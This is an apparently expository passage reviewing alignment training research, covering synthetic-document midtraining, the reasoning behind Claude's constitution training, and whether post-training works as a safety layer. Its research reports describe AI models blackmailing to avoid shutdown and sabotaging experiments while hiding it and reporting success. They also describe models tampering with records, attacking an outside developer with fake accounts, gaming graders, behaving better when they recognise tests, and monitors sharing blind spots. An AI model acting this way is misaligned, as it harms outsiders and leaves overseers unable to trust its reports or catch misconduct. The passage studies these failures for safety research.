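The same explanation might apply to the documents about misbehaving AI, since post-training included preference training, which benefited from toxic data in the earlier study. But it doesn't explain why bad documents did harm when they came late. Perhaps there were too few of them, or a model may have to encounter a concept early in training to represent it separately. The model trained on bad documents throughout also became much better behaved near the start of midtraining, and Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this. Good documents still led to lower misalignment than bad ones after post-training, so the result gives developers no reason to add stories of misconduct.

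### The same demonstrations can teach different values

A stronger argument for adding documents before fine-tuning is that they can teach a model what its later examples are meant to show. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrated this using training conversations in which an assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could come from a taste for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses.

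The team wrote two versions of a Model Spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. For each version, they trained a copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents discussing that version. Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on cheese. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese data showed these values less strongly.

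Bayes' rule again suggests why both steps mattered. Suppose that after training on the documents, a model has a 9% chance of acting on affordability, a 1% chance of acting on American origin and a 90% chance of having no preference. A model with either value would always choose the cheese chosen in the examples, while a model with no preference would choose it only half the time. Ten examples therefore make having no preference about 1,000 times less likely relative to either value, but they don't change the 9 to 1 ratio between the values, which came from the documents. The chance of acting on affordability rises to about 89%.

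Li, Wichers and colleagues then tested the method on more serious behavior. In the tests, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The trusted fine-tuning data contained only single questions and answers, without tools. The Model Spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

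| Training | Misalignment rate, Qwen2.5 32B | Misalignment rate, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Fine-tuning alone is the fairest baseline for measuring what the documents added. Compared with that baseline, the documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5 and a much smaller one for Qwen3, where fine-tuning with reasoning had already removed most of the misalignment.

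The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed for a given result, by about 40-fold for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the reduction was 60-fold when the examples had no written-out reasoning and 10-fold when they did. These figures overstate any saving in total trusted data because they exclude the documents themselves, which came to 41 million tokens. The advantage disappeared for Qwen3 when fine-tuning used up to 80,000 examples with reasoning, because both methods brought misalignment close to zero and the test could no longer distinguish them. Each point in this comparison came from a single training run, whereas the results in the table are averages over four.

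### What was wrong with Claude 4

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a similar failure in its own models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded this behavior, other training might have caused it, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so the models reverted to their pretraining prior.

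They favor the last explanation. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of chat without tools, so it gave little direction for a model acting on its own. They think the model treated the test scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. To test this, they changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a different, randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good conduct more to the character of Claude than to AI systems in general. But misconduct was still fairly common under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

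Later training results also support this diagnosis. Better safety data reduced the misconduct, and further reinforcement learning on harmlessness reduced it even in a model without the new data. If the existing safety training had been rewarding blackmail, more of that training should have increased the misconduct.

### Good behavior with and without good reasons

The obvious way to fill such a gap is to train on examples of the missing situations. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI with a strong goal has an unethical way of achieving it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the AI declined to do anything wrong. Training Sonnet 4 on these reduced its average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

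The team then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as one to be open about uncertainty and strongly opposed to deception, and removed the instruction before training. The model in these transcripts also declined to misbehave, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. Training on the best version reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%. Expanding this dataset to 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%.

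Two published transcripts show the difference. In one, generated without the additional instruction, an AI that inspects fishing boats considers sabotaging a competing system. It rejects the idea as a threat to its integrity, but spends most of its reasoning on boat safety and the upcoming contest. In the other, an AI that could falsify performance data says the measure is unfair, lists its duties to be honest and follow the rules, and decides to object openly. The final action alone reveals little about which other actions would be wrong. The stated reasons apply to many more situations, and a model trained to produce them may come to rely on them in new ones.

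The most efficient dataset was also the least like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. The model uses no tools and makes no decision about its own survival. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations gave about the same result as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. A small chat dataset can therefore correct how a model behaves as an agent, even though ordinary chat-based safety training had failed to do so.

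Training on test-like scenarios also made the test less informative. It lowered the misalignment rate on similar scenarios but did not improve results on a broader automated assessment for many kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best in that assessment's overall category of misaligned behavior. Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, so judged by that score alone it would have seemed about as safe as the later Claude Opus 4.5, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

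Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, together with stories about admirable AI characters. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Stories were effective here, unlike the rewritten novels that Tice and colleagues used. Many of the stories narrated the AI's thoughts and its reasons for acting, and the models were probably larger than those Tice and colleagues trained, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of a story matter.

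The model learned the facts of the constitution better from documents than from the same material presented as chat. The difference was smaller for open-ended questions about the model's values. The researchers suggest that models learn facts mostly from documents in pretraining, and learn from chat mainly how to use what they know.

### Timing, quantity, quality and diversity

The advice dataset is strong evidence that trusted data doesn't have to come early. The team used it to fine-tune a model that Anthropic had already released, and it worked better per token than anything else they tried. In the agent tests of Li, Wichers and colleagues, training on the documents also came later than the word "midtraining" suggests. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that those tests used models that had already gone through instruction tuning. The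 models had therefore learned to be assistants before they were trained on the documents, and the team's own fine-tuning came after that.

Li, Tang and colleagues' study of short safety notes, mentioned earlier, also offers some evidence for using trusted data during pretraining. They built an artificial medical world in which the only forbidden knowledge was which compounds cause a given harm. After they removed all text that stated this directly, a small model could still infer it from descriptions of side effects. When an attacker supplied the opening of the reply, the model gave a forbidden answer 31% of the time. Inserting verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" throughout the remaining text reduced this to 8%. But the model was also taught in post-training to write these verdicts and to stop after writing "unsafe", so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from starting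 early.

An early correction would still be worthwhile if it lasted longer. Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution, and trained them all further with reinforcement learning. The three kept their advantage over the fourth throughout. However, the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behavior, so it put little pressure on the models to unlearn the correction. The team doesn't claim that the documents would protect a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

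Later training on unrelated data can erase the advantage of one kind of trusted data over another. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction data. The documents contained about 27 times as many tokens as the answers, so the original difference may have come mostly from the amount of data.

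Dataset size can't explain the main results on Claude. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts. More data did help within each method, and the blackmail rate was still falling when the set of constitution documents reached 350 million tokens. But the difference between 15% and 3% came from changing the responses, and the advice dataset was smaller than either of the others.

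The effect of explaining reasons is harder to separate from the effect of response quality. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Leaving out a step that improved the users' questions raised it only to 2%. The rewriting probably produced better explanations, but it may also have produced better advice, a more consistent character or clearer limits. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most.

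Li, Wichers and colleagues tested more cleanly whether explaining reasons helps. They expanded a five-rule Model Spec into two versions of equal length. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other split the rules into many narrower ones. The amount of training data was the same for every version. Both expansions reduced misalignment, so greater detail helped even without reasons.

The explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure was 20% with the plain rules, 12% with the additional rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Reasons should help most with this failure, because a model can reinterpret a rule more easily if it hasn't been given the rule's purpose.

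More diverse training data also seems to help. Kutasov and colleagues took existing safety tasks for reinforcement learning and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were no help in answering them. Sonnet 4's base model, after some initial fine-tuning, improved slightly but significantly faster on the agent tests when its training included these tasks. Poor coverage may therefore be partly fixable with little effort, since a model can learn that its usual standards still apply when tools are present without actually using them.

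The variety of data needed to correct a model probably depends on what the model learned before. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned chat models with bad answers from one of 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or summaries about sports. They then trained the models on good answers from each combination in turn. Good answers from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero, even when they were unrelated to the bad ones. These models had behaved well before they were misaligned, so the good answers only had to restore that default. If Claude 4 never learned how to behave as an agent, it had no such default to return to.

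Separate work at Google DeepMind suggests that fine-tuning is easier to get right than document training. The team, which reported its results in an informal research update, applied both methods to Gemini 3 Flash and tested it in four settings unlike its training data, including long conversations with a simulated user with delusions. Fine-tuning on chat improved behavior in all four settings. Training on documents improved it in most, and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning. But the team spent weeks on document training without seeing any benefit, and often damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions of the model could list the intended values but didn't reliably act on them.

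### Who writes the trusted data

In all of these studies, language models wrote most or all of the trusted material, and they often checked it too. People typically chose the principles and wrote the instructions. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents, which would take a person 28 years to read at one per minute, day and night.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice that reduced its own misalignment from 22% to about 1%. The model behaved better with the constitution in its context, and training made that behavior the default, so this is another example of elicitation.

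The weakness of this approach is that the writer and the checker may share a fault. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used to score answers in reinforcement learning. This worked worse than just removing the transcripts in which the AI misbehaved. They believe that the preference model, like Claude, was poor at recognizing good conduct in these scenarios.

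Harmless-looking data can also pass on tendencies of the model that wrote it, and a check only for bad actions would miss them. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared models trained on records of agents at work, which Gemini and Claude had written from the same benign instructions. The model trained on Gemini's records leaked confidential information in 15.5% of tests and the one trained on Claude's in 11.0%, compared with 4.6% for the baseline. Neither set made the model noticeably more likely to blackmail someone. Askin and colleagues found that a misaligned model's answers to harmless prompts could pass on its misalignment to a student model when both had started from the same aligned model.

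Checking each example separately can also miss faults in the dataset as a whole. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it generated examples of this. Each example was reasonable, but there were too many, and the model began asking for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?". The team now has a language model read the examples in large batches and list recurring patterns, then counts how often each one appears. In one dataset, more than a fifth of the answers began by validating the user's feelings. Removing those answers and retraining reduced such openings from 26% to 20% of the model's replies, but made no clear difference to how often it confirmed a user's delusions.

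## How much can post-training be relied on as a safety layer?

Post-training makes harmful behavior much rarer in situations developers have prepared for, but it is not reliable enough to be the only protection where one failure could do serious harm. A safety layer is anything that lowers the rate of harmful behavior in deployment. It has to work under pressure, such as when breaking a rule is the easiest way to finish a task, and keep working after further training.

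### When layers multiply

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of situations, and a monitor that reviews its actions would miss misconduct in 10% of situations. If these failures are independent, harm gets past both layers in 1% × 10% = 0.1% of situations. If the monitor misses every case in which the model misbehaves, the rate stays at 1% and the monitor adds nothing. In general,

$$P(\text{harm gets through})=P(\text{model fails})\times P(\text{monitor misses it}\mid\text{model fails}).$$

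Post-training and monitoring are likely to fail in the same situations when developers build both from similar trusted data. Suppose 10% of situations are unlike anything in that data. The model misbehaves in 10% of these and in no others, while the monitor misses misconduct in 55% of these and 5% of the rest. Averaged across all situations, the model's misbehavior rate is still 1% and the monitor's miss rate is still 10%, but harm now gets through in 10% × 10% × 55% = 0.55% of situations. A cruder monitor that missed 30% of misconduct in every kind of situation would let harm through in only 0.3%.

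Tests built from the same data would miss the problem, because in familiar situations the model never misbehaves and the monitor catches 95% of misconduct.

### New failures after progress on the old ones

By 2026, Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the scenarios in which its models had blackmailed people. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other failures in models from six developers. They invented workplace scenarios, had an AI auditor play the people and tools, and ran three of the scenarios 20 times per model.

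In one scenario, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment because the experiment might stop a model from withdrawing its consent to training. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one run, it overwrote the data the experiment depended on with zeros, then reported that everything had gone well. Ten of the eleven other models never interfered secretly, though all of them sometimes stopped or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team.

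In another scenario, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent to tidy up records that show a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. GPT-5.5 also made the opposite mistake, warning investors from the founder's laptop without permission. In a simulated AI company, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email external auditors. After the company's systems blocked the email, the model helped a hesitant employee raise a confidential safety problem with outsiders.

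These results show that progress on blackmail left other serious failures in place. In several of them, the model was acting on a moral objection, so training it to care more about harm would not obviously help. The results don't show how often such failures happen in real use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced them. They also refined the scenarios against particular models, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. A model that never failed in 20 runs of a scenario could still have a failure rate of up to about 14% in it.

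Models that act as monitors can fail for the same reason. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on moral grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judge had to label whether Sonnet had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when told that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train such refusals away, but 16.7% of the time when told that "compliant" labels would be used as the negative examples instead. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but the model then usually declined to give a label.

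An agent that sabotages an experiment on moral grounds could therefore escape detection because its monitor shares the objection. A judge from another developer may be more independent, since GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label only 11.1% of the time. But the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to hold strongly, and other models may misjudge transcripts about other subjects.

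### The AISI incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software project of a developer who had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it.

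*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The testers had given it internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally accompany Anthropic's public models, so post-training was one of the few safety layers left. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the developer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. Adding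 a section that explicitly forbade the attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Forbidding the attack worked much better than supplying facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion, but nobody can list every forbidden action in advance.

One explanation for the gap is that safety training carried over to direct questions but not to long, difficult tasks. Another is that training rewarded whatever reasoning let the model finish its task. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often argued, on poor evidence, that the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about whether the developer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real projects contain one. All the bad arguments they found supported continuing the attack. They call this motivated reasoning, but say their evidence about its cause is indirect because they don't know how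 Anthropic trained the model.

They also tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges, each of which offered a chance to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
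| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 don't mean the same thing. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same training might go ahead. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

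### Learning to please the grader

Training can also go wrong if the model learns to pursue high scores instead of the conduct the scores are meant to reward. On correctly scored examples, such a model gets the same scores as one that learned to pursue the conduct itself, so those examples can't distinguish the two. If the grader makes mistakes the model can predict, such as favoring confident answers, the score-seeking model scores higher.

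Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The grader and the leadership must disagree because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that its developers like it too.

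Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
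| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would earn a high score, and much less honest otherwise. A safety test could therefore show an improvement only because the model assumes the test rewards honesty.

In related tests of coding style, the grader's preferences influenced the model more as training went on, while conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, had much the same effect throughout, so the late version had not simply become more suggestible. The measure also rose in a model that another lab had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the grader's preference shifted the original model's behavior by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86.

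Højmark and colleagues studied only one reinforcement learning run, mostly with short programming tasks, and had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the results show a problem that such training may have to correct but don't show how much of it remains afterwards.

### Missing knowledge and suppressed behavior

Post-training usually suppresses abilities that a model still has, while filtering the pretraining data can keep the model from learning them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, using models of 6.9 billion weights trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms related to dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents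 among these. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training and caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models on biology questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Models trained on data filtered to remove this knowledge did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by post-training. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training protection, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

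A determined attacker could train on more than 305 million tokens, which is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if they had a search tool. Adding a post-training method that disrupts the processing of harmful text made this less of a problem, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both further training and information in the prompt.

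Filtering is also much less suited to preventing misconduct such as sabotage or fraud. Detailed knowledge of viruses comes from a limited set of documents, whereas a model can sabotage an experiment using ordinary programming skills and knowledge of what its colleagues expect to see. Filtering out everything that teaches those skills would make the model useless. Tendencies are also easier to restore than knowledge. Six thousand examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while 305 million tokens did not fully restore the biology knowledge that filtering had removed.

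The difference between refusing to share knowledge and lacking it matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Developers can't monitor or recall downloaded copies, and users can remove any input or output filters. Refusals still protect people who use the model as released, but they offer little protection against someone willing to train it on a hundred examples. If the released model lacks the knowledge, each copy also lacks it until someone trains that copy on it.

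Suppressed behavior is less of a problem in a closed model because the developer controls further training and can add monitoring or withdraw the model. The developer can also give trusted users access to a database of sensitive information that the model never learned. Anthropic has studied a related method that stores such knowledge in separate parts of a model, which the developer can switch on or off.

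### Checks outside the model

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may fail when the model does. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a similar incident at Anthropic, where the monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable. AISI discovered its own incident when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, a check that did not depend on the model's account of what it was doing.

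Searching records afterwards can find failures that other layers missed, but sometimes only months later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found nothing else as serious, though Claude may share some blind spots with the models it was reviewing.

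Outside evaluators are more likely to test for problems the developer did not think of. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models, a result AISI obtained before the public release. But an evaluation prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and developers can decline to take part. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released the model without first submitting it to AISI.

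Limits on what a model can reach are probably the safety layer most independent of its training. A model in a test system with no internet connection can't attack a real developer, whatever it believes about the developer. The limits can still fail, as they did in Anthropic's four incidents, when a configuration error had connected the models to the internet and the prompt told them they were in a simulation. But such an error has little to do with gaps in the model's training, so the two failures should coincide less often.

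### Better behavior or better test-taking?

Developers' best evidence for relying on post-training is that good behavior now extends well beyond the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, training on ethical advice in chat made a model behave much better as an agent. The newer Claude models also did far better than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations, and Opus 5.5 did not continue the attack in any replay of the original incident. Most of the newer models gave the right reason for holding back.

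Skeptics can reply that training on ethical advice may have taught the models that graders reward ethical behavior, which would improve their behavior in anything that looks like a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulations, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say that this difference alone could explain the improvement. Højmark and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which training against covert misconduct carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

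A more direct test is to suppress a model's internal signs of recognizing a test and see whether its behavior changes. Lynch and colleagues report that this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%, so its perfect score depended partly on recognizing the test. The model still did not blackmail in about 93% of runs, which suggests that training had done more than teach it to spot tests, unless the suppression was incomplete.

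Even if Opus 5.5's good behavior is genuine, 300 simulated runs without an attack show only that its attack rate in such situations is probably below 1%. If the model also ran in an isolated environment that failed independently in 1% of cases, both would fail together in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. Confirming a rate that low by testing the model alone would take about 30,000 runs without an attack, and the result would hold only if the model behaved in those runs as it does when it detects no signs of a test.
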